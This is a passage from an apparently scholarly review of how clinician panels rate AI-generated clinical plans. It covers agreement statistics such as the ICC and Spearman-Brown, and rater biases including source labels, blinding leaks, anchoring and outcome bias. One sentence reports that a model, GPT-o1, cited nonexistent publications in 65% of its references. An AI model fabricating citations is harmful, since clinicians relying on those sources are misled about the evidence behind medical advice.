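In Rheum2Guide, an early study of this kind, four rheumatologists chose among plans by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a hospital's rheumatology board for 20 invented patients (Labinsky, Nagler and colleagues, 2024, *Vignette-based comparative analysis of ChatGPT and specialist treatment decisions for rheumatic patients*). They preferred the board's plan in 110 of 160 choices. They were not told who had written each plan, but GPT-4's plans were typically ten times as long as the board's, and Labinsky and colleagues acknowledge that the length may have revealed which plans came from the models.

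Doctors also did better in a study of Google's AI co-clinician, a system that talks to patients over a video call. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026), ten resident doctors played the patients in 20 invented cases and scored each consultation as soon as it ended. The 120 consultations were split evenly among the co-clinician, a simpler version of it, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime and a group of three primary care physicians. On a general question about the quality of the management plan, the physicians averaged 90% and the co-clinician 82%. The gap was wider, 88% to 69%, on a checklist of the treatment steps each case called for. In the case of unstable angina, for example, the co-clinician sent the patient to the emergency room but would not say which tests were needed. The residents knew when they were talking to a physician, so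 they were blinded only for comparisons among the AI systems.

These studies used different generations of models and compared them with humans ranging from a hospital board to doctors working outside their own field, so it is not surprising that their results conflict. The results also depend on which experts did the rating, and the agreement statistics give some idea of how much.

### The ICC for one rater and for a panel

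The most common agreement statistic in these studies is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It has one value for a single rater and another, usually higher, for the average of a panel. Both follow from the earlier model of a rating. Let V be the variance in quality between plans, and let E be the combined variance of severity and noise. Leaving out any shared shift, and assuming that each of k raters scores every plan independently:

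ICC for one rater = V / (V + E)

ICC for the average of k raters = V / (V + E/k)

The earlier illustration used a standard deviation of 1.7 points for severity and noise together, so E is 2.89. If V is 1, the ICC is 0.26 for one rater, 0.51 for the average of three and 0.78 for the average of ten. The ICC rises because averaging more ratings gives a more stable score, even though the raters agree with one another no better than before.

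Researchers do not need to know V and E to convert one figure into the other. If r is the ICC for one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the ICC for the average of k similar raters:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the diabetes pilot, the one-rater ICC ranged from 0.045 for diagnosis to 0.771 for Western treatment. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability of the average rating from a panel of 30. For diagnosis, it gives (30 × 0.045) / (1 + 29 × 0.045), or about 0.59, which matches the 0.585 that Zhang and colleagues report for the panel. For Western treatment, it gives 0.99.

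The formula can also be rearranged to give the ICC for a single rater, r = R / (k − (k − 1)R). In the Chinese medicine study, Xie and colleagues report only the ICC for the average of their five raters. It ranged from 0.748 for the instructions for use to 0.940 for the Western diagnosis, and they describe the scoring as highly reliable. The corresponding ICCs for a single rater are about 0.37 and 0.76.

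The table applies the formula to panels of the same size:

| Study and dimension | One rater | Three raters | Five raters | Ten raters | Thirty raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, diagnosis | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Jafari and colleagues, all dimensions | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Xie and colleagues, instructions for use | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
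| Zhang and colleagues, Western treatment | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

If the one-rater ICC is above zero, the ICC of the panel's average rating approaches 1 as raters are added. On a widely used scale, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent. The diabetes panel's judgments of diagnosis had a one-rater ICC of only 0.045, but with 64 raters the ICC of their average would be excellent on this scale. A paper that reports only the ICC of the average can therefore make raters seem to agree closely when they hardly agree.

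Readers need the panel's figure to judge how stable the average scores are, and the single-rater figure to predict whether one colleague would share the panel's opinion or how well a hospital could check AI plans with one reviewer. Some researchers provide both. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions*, for example, reports an ICC for patient safety of 0.25 for one rater and 0.49 for the average of three. The researchers advise readers to treat differences between models on patient safety as provisional.

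### What the ICC leaves out

Raters may agree on which plans are better but not on how many points they deserve. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), the one-rater ICC for consultation scores was between 0.53 and 0.57, but correlations between pairs of raters, which ignore how harshly each rater scores, ranged from about 0.57 to 0.92.

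The ICC has two versions, which differ in how they handle rater severity. Absolute agreement counts differences in severity as disagreement, while consistency ignores them and so usually gives a higher figure. Consistency is enough if every rater scores every plan and the researchers only want a ranking. Absolute agreement is needed if the scores have to mean something on their own, such as that a plan is safe enough to use.

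In *Comparative Evaluation and Performance of Large Language Models in Clinical Infection Control Scenarios*, Wong, Chiu and colleagues (2025) had sixteen doctors and nurses in Hong Kong rate infection-control advice from three language models. They used the consistency version of the ICC, which ignores differences in how severely raters score. The ICC for the average of all sixteen raters ranged from 0.41 for coherence to 0.82 for conciseness, which implies about 0.04 and 0.22 for one rater. Differences between raters accounted for 30% to 48% of the variance in scores, depending on the dimension, while differences between the clinical scenarios accounted for less than 3%. Doctors gave the advice an average of 38.8 out of 50 and nurses gave it 32.1, so a panel of doctors alone would have reported a noticeably better result for the same advice.

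The ICC also depends on how much the plans differ in quality. If all the plans are about equally good, V is small and the ICC is low, even if the raters' scores are always close. In the diabetes pilot, agreement was highest on Western treatment, where the average scores for the six plans ranged from 1.37 to 4.07, and lowest on diagnosis, where the averages were all within 0.63 points of one another. The experts may have judged diagnoses as well as they judged treatments, but agreed less by this measure because the plans' diagnoses were closer in quality.

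This may also explain a result in the Chinese medicine study. The panel ICC for prescriptions was 0.90 for the AI reports and 0.67 for the doctors' reports. Xie and colleagues describe the ratings of AI reports as more consistent, but the AI reports probably varied more in quality, since they included some of the best in the study as well as reports from models that repeatedly gave the same diagnosis. For the instructions for use, the ICC was about 0.64 within each group but 0.75 for all reports combined. Several models scored more than a point above the doctors on that dimension, so combining the groups added this gap to the variation between reports.

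In a study that mixes AI and human plans, a gap between the two groups' ratings raises the ICC even if it comes from bias. If every rater gives AI plans an extra half point for their style, that half point counts as a real difference between plans, because all the raters add it. Shared bias can therefore make the ratings look more reliable.

The choice of statistic also affects measured agreement when raters choose between plans. In Rheum2Guide, the raters chose the board's first-line plan 63 times out of 80, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was −0.03. With so strong a preference, two raters would make the same choice about 64% of the time by chance, and a kappa of −0.03 means that they did so about 63% of the time. The raters generally preferred the board's plans but did not agree on which cases were exceptions.

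Simple percentages of agreement have the opposite problem, because they do not correct for chance. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of AI triage tools, two clinicians gave the same score 49% of the time and came within one point of each other 89% of the time. The 89% is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because the scale had only six points. Two people who picked 4, 5 or 6 at random would be within one point of each other 78% of the time.

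Strong agreement among raters does not establish that their scores are right. In the diabetes pilot, the thirty raters agreed most on the Western treatment dimension, where Doubao received the lowest average score of the three general-purpose models, 1.37. Two clinicians later reviewed what the three models had written about Western treatment. They judged that Doubao's plan dealt adequately with five of the eight areas they checked, including thyroid problems and fatty liver, while the other two models' plans dealt adequately with none. Zhang and colleagues had not asked the raters for their reasons, so we can't tell what the raters objected to in Doubao's plan.

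### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues asked their raters, three psychiatrists, for reasons. The psychiatrists scored single chatbot replies rather than full clinical plans, so the figures may not apply to plans. But several of the dimensions they scored, including correctness, potential harm and practical next steps, resemble those that panels use for plans.

The replies came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, which each answered 90 invented messages. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how directly the user described it, and they covered risks such as suicide, self-harm, psychosis, addiction and eating disorders. The psychiatrists did not know which model had written a reply. The rubric described each point on the five-point scale for all eight dimensions, and the psychiatrists had practiced with it together. Agreement was still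 poor on every dimension:

| Dimension | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of an AI system | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

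Jafari and colleagues also measured disagreement in points, as the average distance of the three scores from their mean. They describe it as worst for suicide and self-harm, at 0.60 and 0.57, but their own figures show marginally more disagreement over replies that might reinforce hallucinations than over those about suicide (0.602 against 0.598). Disagreement was lowest for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, at 0.46. These differences are modest, since scores of 4, 4 and 5 give a distance of 0.44, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. Still, the gap between suicide and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder was larger than chance would readily produce, and one might have expected clearer safety standards to bring the psychiatrists closer together on suicide.

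Interviews after the scoring suggested that the psychiatrists had different ideas of a good reply. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly generous to replies that could not. B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because a user may close the chat after a safe but cold reply and never try again. C looked for cultural context and an explicit statement of the chatbot's limits, because a chatbot does not know who is reading or what help they can get. A's scores averaged 4.19, B's 3.76 and C's 3.64. A gave a higher score than C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%.

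Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that neither more training nor a larger panel would resolve it. They recommend that raters state their clinical outlook before they start rating and that researchers keep scores from different outlooks separate instead of averaging them.

### Principle or measurement error?

There is good evidence that raters A and C had a principled disagreement on the dimension about the limits of an AI system. A's average was 1.69 points above C's, C gave nearly every reply the same score, and both could explain their standard clearly. The same may be true of empathy, where the gap was 1.24 points. The gaps on the other dimensions were 0.41 to 0.73 points and have other plausible explanations.

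One limitation is that the study had only three psychiatrists, each with a different outlook, so it cannot separate a clinical philosophy from a personal habit. A, for example, may simply be a lenient marker. A better test would recruit several psychiatrists with each outlook and check whether they agree more with one another than with the rest, though adding psychiatrists would not necessarily raise the one-rater ICC. The narrow confidence interval around the overall ICC, 0.245 to 0.293, does not help much here, because a large number of replies cannot make up for a small number of psychiatrists.

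The interviews also may not reflect how the psychiatrists actually scored, because people can explain their scores coherently afterwards even if they did not apply that reasoning consistently at the time. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so the study could not measure how often they would have scored the same reply differently. The MYCIN raters sometimes gave different marks to identical treatments for the same patient, and some of the disagreement between psychiatrists could come from similar inconsistency.

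A restricted range probably lowered the ICC for harm. C's scores averaged 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, which leaves little room to distinguish between replies. The meaning of these scores is also unclear, because Jafari and colleagues describe 5 as the best score on every dimension but later interpret C's high scores as a sign that C saw more potential for harm. If 5 was the best score, C was strict about disclaimers but lenient about harm, which does not fit their description of C as consistently demanding.

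*Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026) also attributes a low ICC to physicians' individual thresholds for justifiable reasoning. Four physicians rated AI-written health summaries, and the ICC for their average rating was 0.65 for relevance but −0.09, effectively zero, for whether the reasoning was justifiable. However, the paper used a version of the ICC that ignores differences in how severely raters score, so stricter thresholds alone would not explain the low figure. The summaries may not have differed much in how justifiable their reasoning was, or the physicians may have understood the question differently.

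Poor anchors, meaning unclear descriptions of what earns each score, may also cause some disagreement. The psychiatrists used a new rubric and hardly separated the severity of harm from its likelihood, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two sets of scores. A clearer rubric might have helped there. But clearer anchors can also hide a disagreement of principle. If the rubric had required an explicit reminder for a high score on the limits of an AI system, A and C would probably have given the same score without settling whether the reminder matters.

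The study is strong evidence that experts can apply the same rubric very differently, and reasonable evidence that their values explain some of the difference. It does not show how much of the disagreement about harm or correctness would remain with more raters, more varied replies and better anchors.

### Specific items and global ratings

If vague questions cause part of the disagreement, more concrete ones should reduce it, and the co-clinician study offers some support for this. A second resident repeated 10 of the 20 cases, so Shah and colleagues could compare how the two residents ranked the physicians, the co-clinician and GPT-Realtime. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

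For the checklists written for each case, tau ranged from 0.55 for triage to 0.88 for history taking. It varied much more for the questions that applied to every case. Tau was 0.86 for whether the doctor asked about family history, but 0.14 for how clearly the doctor explained things and −0.06 for how well the doctor dealt with the patient's concerns. Shah and colleagues conclude that narrow items tied to observable behavior were more reproducible than several broader ratings.

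The pattern does not hold for the items closest to a clinical plan. Tau was 0.59 for the checklist of treatment steps and 0.64 for the general question about the management plan, a difference that means little with so few repeated cases. Whether an item is concrete may matter more than whether it is specific to a case, since asking about family history is a general item but easy to verify. The checklists also had a statistical advantage because each checklist score adds up several questions, so some of the noise cancels out, as it does when a panel averages several raters.

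Each resident played the patient separately, so the two also scored different consultations. A low tau could mean they had different standards or that the same system performed differently on the two occasions. Having both score the same recordings would separate these explanations.

Studies of suicide risk provide a closer comparison with the psychiatrists. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) reanalyzes ratings in which people checked replies for particular features, such as whether the reply named the danger or directed the user to a specific resource. Kappa averaged 0.73 and was at least 0.64 for every feature. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists independently sorted 20 posts into four levels of suicide risk and never differed by more than one level. Kappa was at least 0.94, but this version of kappa gives partial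 credit for near misses, and 20 posts is a small sample.

Clinicians can therefore agree fairly well on how dangerous a message is and on what a reply contains. The three psychiatrists had to judge how good the reply was, which is harder. A panel that scores clinical plans could likewise expect more agreement on whether a plan orders a particular test than on whether the plan is appropriate overall. But someone has to choose the checklist items in advance, and they can miss a serious fault that no one anticipated. Shah and colleagues note that earlier research on medical students found global ratings more reliable and valid than case-specific checklists. They suspect this may not hold for AI systems, which can conduct a fluent, professional consultation while omitting a question or treatment step that the case requires.

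## Experiments on rater bias

Researchers can test for a bias that all the raters share, which agreement statistics cannot detect, by changing something irrelevant to a plan's quality, such as its author's name, and checking whether the scores change. Much of the experimental evidence on clinicians comes from tasks close to plan scoring, such as rating written advice or choosing a treatment. How far it applies to plan scores depends on how similar the tasks are.

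### Beliefs about the author

Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, asked 43 licensed clinicians in Sweden, nearly all of them psychologists, to rate replies to six letters from a newspaper's mental health column. Each letter came with the expert's published reply and one by GPT-4. The researchers gave the model 20 other columns to draw on, told it to imitate their style, and then removed signs of AI writing, such as bullet points, from its replies. The clinicians scored each reply from 1 to 5 and guessed whether an expert or an AI had written it.

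They guessed correctly 45% of the time, which is no better than chance. But their guesses went closely with their scores:

| Dimension | AI wrote it | Expert wrote it | Rater believed AI wrote it | Rater believed expert wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | 3.46 | 3.21 | 2.93 | 3.75 |
| Emotional empathy | 3.45 | 3.05 | 2.42 | 4.12 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.67 | 3.39 | 2.91 | 4.19 |
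| Motivational empathy | 3.66 | 3.27 | 2.83 | 4.13 |

The AI's replies scored slightly higher than the experts', though only the differences in emotional and motivational empathy were statistically significant. Replies that the clinicians believed were written by experts scored higher than those they believed were written by AI, and this gap was much larger. When the clinicians chose between the two replies to a letter, about 94% of the time they preferred the one they believed an expert had written.

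Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this correlation as a bias toward experts, but clinicians' opinions of a reply could instead have shaped their beliefs about who wrote it. A clinician who finds a reply cold or shallow may conclude that a machine wrote it. Because the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, both explanations fit the data.

Even if the whole association were bias, it would have had little effect on the comparison between the AI and the experts, because raters guessed authorship so poorly. The distortion is roughly the effect of believing that a text has a human author, multiplied by the share of human texts that raters take for human minus the share of AI texts they take for human. That difference is 1 if raters always guess correctly and 0 if they guess at random. With 45% correct, it is −0.10, which slightly favors the AI. Multiplying this by the 0.82-point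 gap in scientific quality gives the AI an advantage of 0.08 points, about a third of its lead.

A better test is to vary the stated author at random or to hide it from some raters. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) takes the second approach and reports that experts rated AI answers to medical questions significantly higher when they did not know the source. In contrast, according to the news report *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal medicine faculty in a randomized study rated AI consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's. They also adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates whatever they believed the source to be. This task is closer to judging a clinical plan, since a consultation ends in advice on what to do for a patient. However, similar averages do not prove that the label has no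 effect, because a small study could easily miss a shift of a few tenths of a point.

*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit et al., 2026) compared ratings with and without blinding. Five physicians at an Israeli hospital put 25 treatment questions about real patients to three AI systems and rated the 75 answers, knowing which system had written each. They then submitted 25 new questions, and for each one researchers sent back three AI answers and one human answer without saying which was which. The median satisfaction score for the AI answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages (p = 0.90).

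This is weak evidence that knowing the source makes no difference, because other things changed too. In the open stage the physicians questioned the systems themselves, up to ten times per problem, and may have preferred answers they had steered, which could have offset a penalty for AI. The questions also differed, and five physicians are too few to represent the profession. Ben Shitrit and colleagues calculated that they could detect a difference of about half a point if scores had a standard deviation of 1. A shared shift as large as the one in the earlier model of a rating would therefore have been near the limit of what they could detect.

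Clinicians may also think less of a colleague who uses AI. Medical Economics (2025) reports a randomized experiment in which 276 clinicians from an academic health system rated a physician's clinical skill lower when the physician appeared to rely on generative AI for a treatment decision. The drop was largest when the AI was the main decision-maker, and smaller when the physician used it only to check a decision. The participants rated the physician, not the plan, but a low opinion of the author could easily affect a plan's score. In a trial like Goh and colleagues', where some physicians worked with GPT-4, it would matter whether graders knew who had used it.

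### When blinding leaks

Raters can still guess the source of a reply when the author's name is removed. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, Lamm, Herbener and colleagues (2026) had 54 psychologists and doctors, mostly in Denmark and Sweden, rate replies to five invented messages from patients taking an online course of cognitive behavioral therapy for persistent physical symptoms. Each message had one reply by a psychologist and one by Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model. The raters correctly identified 79% of the human replies and 63% of the AI's, although Lamm and colleagues had predicted that they would do no better than chance.

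The raters' comments suggest how they told the human replies from the AI's. Many described the human replies as informal, wordy or uneven, and often gave this as their reason for thinking a person had written them. They found the AI's replies polished but generic, and sometimes too empathetic. Lamm and colleagues suggest that polish was a less reliable clue than unevenness, because experienced therapists can also write polished text. Translation may have added to the unevenness, because the psychologists wrote in Danish and the translator kept their errors and idioms as far as possible. The model wrote directly in English.

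The raters thought a human had written 79% of the psychologists' replies and 37% of the AI's. The difference is 0.42, where 0 would mean that blinding worked perfectly and 1 that it failed completely. If believing in a human author added 0.82 points, as on the most pessimistic reading of the Swedish data, the AI's replies would have lost about a third of a point relative to the psychologists'. Yet the two sets of replies scored almost the same for overall quality (4.00 for the AI and 3.96 for the psychologists), and the AI's scored higher for empathy (4.31 and 4.08). We can't tell from these ratings whether the raters' beliefs had little effect or the AI's replies would have done even better with effective blinding.

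Asking raters about authorship may have influenced their scores. Lamm and colleagues asked about it alongside the quality ratings for every reply, so raters knew from the start that some replies came from an AI. Collecting all the scores before mentioning authorship would avoid this and make it harder for raters to adjust a score to justify a guess. The guesses are still worth collecting, because readers can't judge how well the blinding worked if they are told only that raters were blinded.

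### Length, polish and rewriting

In *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation*, evaluators rated progress notes that therapists had written with and without AI tools. The AI-assisted notes scored higher on every criterion except conciseness. Clinicians remarked that the notes from Microsoft Copilot were longer and had more "fluff" than those from a custom model. This suggests that evaluators can penalize padding when the scoring form includes a criterion for it. With a holistic score, they would have to decide for themselves how much padding matters.

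The result does not establish that length raised the other scores, since the longer notes may also have contained more useful information. The Rheum2Guide raters usually preferred the rheumatology board's plans, even though they were much shorter. In Lamm and colleagues' study, the AI and human replies had similar median lengths (1,674 and 1,587 characters), so length probably does not explain the higher empathy scores, but polish or the choice of content could.

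None of these studies had raters from the same pool score the same plan written in two styles. One version could use the complete sentences and headings typical of a language model, and the other the clipped notes of a busy doctor, with identical drugs, doses, tests and follow-up. Any difference in scores would then have to come from the style. Without such an experiment, the evidence that clinicians notice style is much stronger than the evidence on how much it changes their scores.

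Many researchers try to remove the problem by making all the plans look alike. In their blinded stage, Ben Shitrit and colleagues gave AI and human answers a similar layout, length and writing style. The human answers scored higher for reliability, new information and clarity, although the overall medians were the same. The p-values for the three differences were between 0.01 and 0.05, and the researchers tested eight questions, so some of these differences may well be due to chance. If they are real, they could mean that human answers do better once AI loses its advantage in presentation.

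Rewriting can remove bullet points, typing errors, stock phrases and differences in tone, but a rater may still recognize a model's plan by its content. For example, a model might suggest six possible tests for a patient when a doctor orders two. An editor who cut four tests to disguise the model's plan would be changing the plan itself. Removing "generic" advice, which was one of the complaints about Llama's replies, would also change the plan. Advice that ignores the patient's circumstances is a fault that raters ought to see.

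Length is partly style and partly content. An editor can safely delete repetition, but cutting a plan to a tenth of its length means deciding which parts matter, which is part of what the raters are supposed to judge. Small changes in wording can also change the clinical advice. For example, replacing "consider a CT scan" with "order a CT scan" makes a decision that the original plan left open. A language model that rewrites a doctor's plan may also make it clearer than the original or fill in a missing detail.

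Evaluators could ask a clinician outside the panel to check that each rewritten plan has the same drugs, doses, tests and follow-up as the original. After scoring, raters could guess who wrote each plan. If they still guessed well, the remaining clues would probably be in the content. Knowing beforehand which features distinguish the authors also helps. For *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles*, 59 doctors and four language models wrote notes on the same two psychiatric cases. Because the cases were the same, researchers can look for systematic differences in the writing before asking anyone to rate it.

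### Anchoring on AI output

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether an AI system's mistakes anchor physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. According to Khusainov's (2026) report for a Russian medical news site, the work consisted of two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. The physicians imagined treating a rare disease with a new drug of unproven effectiveness. An AI system labeled each fictitious patient as likely to be more or less sensitive to the drug. The physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

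In the first experiment, the drug worked, but the AI's classification of patients was wrong. Most physicians gave more doses to the patients the AI had called highly sensitive and judged the drug more effective for them. Vinas and colleagues had expected this mainly from physicians who liked AI or thought the system reliable, but it happened regardless of those attitudes. Khusainov adds that in one of the experiments, the physicians did not recognize that the treatment was completely ineffective.

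Such a mistake could survive feedback. Suppose a drug does nothing and 60% of patients recover anyway. A physician who treats 18 of 20 patients the AI labeled as sensitive to the drug will see about 11 of them recover, and will have only two untreated patients for comparison. Because the label affects whom the physician treats, it also affects the evidence that could have shown that the label was wrong.

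These experiments tested treatment decisions and judgments of effectiveness, but nobody scored a clinical plan. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes two experiments on diagnosis, which also didn't involve scoring plans. In one, a trial by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan, 44 physicians worked through six cases with access to AI suggestions. For half of the physicians, three of the suggestions contained deliberate errors. In one of these, the AI proposed the wrong neurological disease and cited a test result that the physicians had never received. The physicians who were given the errors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given accurate suggestions. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 23 points. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how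 to evaluate its answers.

In the other experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 American clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Seeing systematically biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with working unaided. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used did little to help.

A rater who reads an AI system's plan before thinking about the case is in a similar position. If the plan sounds confident, the rater might accept an unnecessary test or overlook a missing one. Some of the MYCIN raters may have been influenced this way. Reading the plan first plausibly anchors scores, but testing this would require randomizing whether raters see the plan before or after forming their own opinion.

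Asking raters to write down their own plan first should reduce anchoring on the AI's plan, but it may anchor them on their own, as the MYCIN panel's split over penicillin suggests. It may be better for a separate group to agree in advance on the range of acceptable plans, so that raters don't compare the AI's plan only with their own first choice.

### Knowing how the patient fared

The classic experiment on outcome bias in medicine is *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991), in which 112 anesthesiologists reviewed the care in 21 cases that had ended badly. The researchers prepared two versions of each case, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Each anesthesiologist read one version and judged whether the care was appropriate.

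The severity of the injury significantly affected the judgments in 15 of the 21 cases. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the proportion of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28. The anesthesiologists were judging the care as described, and that description was the same in both versions. In an investigation of a real accident, by contrast, records are incomplete, so a reviewer can reasonably treat a terrible outcome as some evidence of a mistake that the record leaves out.

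This is strong evidence of outcome bias in reviews of care. Most studies of AI clinical plans avoid the problem because their vignettes usually end before treatment begins. The risk is greater when researchers compare an AI plan with the care a patient received. If the raters know the patient died, they may mark down the real treatment and favor any plan that departs from it. If the patient recovered, they may do the opposite.

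Ending the record at the moment of decision should solve most of this, provided the raters do not know the patient. In Ben Shitrit and colleagues' study, physicians rated answers to questions about cases from their own practice, so some may have known how the patient was doing when they scored the answers.

### Halo effects and other suspected biases

A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression of a plan influences the scores for separate dimensions. The Swedish study shows signs of this. Scores for the three kinds of empathy had an average correlation of 0.74, and replies that the clinicians attributed to experts also scored higher for scientific quality. But good replies may really be good in several ways at once. Researchers could test for a halo effect by inserting a wrong dose into a well-written plan and checking whether its clarity score falls.

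Ben Shitrit and colleagues found that physicians' satisfaction with the answers was only weakly related to the quality of the sources cited. The physicians were no less satisfied with the model GPT-o1, although 65% of its citations referred to publications that did not exist. The answers' professional appearance may have made them seem reliable, or the physicians may not have checked the references.

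Differences in severity between raters are well documented, as in the Hong Kong infection-control study, but there is less evidence that order or fatigue changes plan scores. Lamm and colleagues halved the number of replies in their survey after a pilot test suggested that it took too long, showed the replies in random order, and excluded five raters who failed attention checks. These precautions are sensible, and the failed checks confirm that some clinicians do not read carefully, but they do not show how much fatigue changes a rater's scores. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) had 68 nurses and physicians each evaluate 21 vignettes in sequence. They measured trust in the AI's recommendations and acceptance of them, which could change over a session for different reasons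 than plan scores do.

The MYCIN ratings remain some of the clearest evidence that local habits of practice matter. In a more recent survey, *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses*, 52 physicians, mostly from North America, Africa and Asia, compared AI and human responses and generally preferred the AI's wherever they worked. But only eight of the physicians were in Asia, and more than half of the 52 had less than five years' experience. The responses were also meant for communication with patients, where local prescribing habits probably matter less than in a treatment plan.

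Researchers often blame disagreement on raters' backgrounds without testing the explanation. *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness*, a study of reproductive counseling for women with rheumatic diseases, used ten rheumatologists as raters. It attributes the subjectivity of their scores to clinical experience, professional judgment and the interpretation of guidelines. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the study did not compare raters who differed in these respects.

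Claims about how financial interest affects plan scores are also mostly conjecture. Several researchers on the study by Ben Shitrit and colleagues worked for its sponsor, so to guard against bias, the team gave the analysis to a blinded researcher who had not collected the data. This protects the analysis but not the choice of questions or comparisons. An experiment could tell a randomly chosen group of raters that they would benefit financially from an AI system's success, though an ethics committee might reasonably object to a real payment.

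### Raters without clinical training

Larger experiments on source labels have used members of the public, and most found lower ratings for advice attributed to AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), 2,280 participants in two studies read identical medical advice under different labels. They rated it less favorably when they believed an AI was involved, even with a physician supervising.

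The effect is often small. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* attributed advice to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. The source accounted for about 3% of the variation in credibility that other factors did not explain, and about 1% of the variation in whether participants thought someone should take the advice. *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* found that participants were less likely to intend to follow a doctor's recommendation when the doctor had AI support rather than another form of support (odds ratio 0.84). If 60% would otherwise have intended to follow the recommendation, that would reduce the figure to about 56%.

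These results do not show how a panel of specialists would score a plan. A patient may object to AI because it seems unable to account for personal circumstances, a concern that *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* calls uniqueness neglect. A specialist can check whether a particular plan accounts for them. Lay raters may also miss serious mistakes. According to PsyPost, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* included an experiment in which 100 online participants were randomly told that an answer came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor with AI assistance. Participants trusted accurate AI answers more when told that a doctor had given them. But they rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers, and were willing to follow harmful advice.

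Clinicians and the public can disagree about the same text. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which professionals and lay people rated answers to sleep questions from ChatGPT and from sleep specialists. Both groups found ChatGPT's answers more empathetic. Lay raters also found them more helpful, but professionals found the specialists' answers more helpful. Averaging the two groups' ratings would have hidden this disagreement.

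### Why the direction varies

Some of the apparent conflict arises because the effect of AI text and the effect of an AI label can point in opposite directions. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) varied them separately, so that some readers saw AI text with a human label and others saw human text with an AI label. Average trust scores were:

| Text written by | Labeled human | Labeled AI |
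|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| Language model | 3.92 | 3.78 |

Readers trusted the AI's text more and the AI label less, and there was no sign that either effect depended on the other. The AI text leads by about 0.23 points when the label is held constant, as in a well-blinded study, but by only 0.11 in an open comparison with accurate labels. If the text's advantage had been half as large, the same label effect would have erased it. These readers rated health information, not clinical plans, so the effect sizes may differ for expert panels, but the same arithmetic applies.

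When people see the AI's answer probably matters too. An article in Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override advice from algorithms, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Some physicians have nonetheless followed wrong AI classifications. A doctor who dislikes AI in principle can still be influenced by its answer when the right treatment is unclear, and in the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, attitudes to AI made no difference. A rater could therefore mark down a plan for coming from an AI and still be influenced by it when judging what the patient needs.

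The AI's role also matters, since clinicians penalized a colleague less for using it as a check. Attitudes may have changed as the models improved and doctors became more familiar with them, which could explain why experts penalized known AI answers in the 2024 study and internal medicine faculty apparently did not in 2026. But the two studies also used different tasks and physicians, so a change over time is only a guess.

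There is good evidence that outcomes can change physicians' judgments of care, that wrong AI suggestions can change their decisions, and that writing style can reveal the author. Evidence is mixed on whether an AI label lowers clinicians' scores, and there is little direct evidence on how much polished writing, rater fatigue or financial interest changes them. Evaluators therefore cannot correct a panel's scores by adding a standard number of points for bias against AI, and in some studies the correction would need to go in the opposite direction.

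## Rubrics with several dimensions

Evaluators can use a rubric to specify in writing what makes a plan good before the rating starts, instead of correcting the panel's scores afterwards. If they ask only how good a plan is, each rater has to choose the criteria.

### Building a rubric

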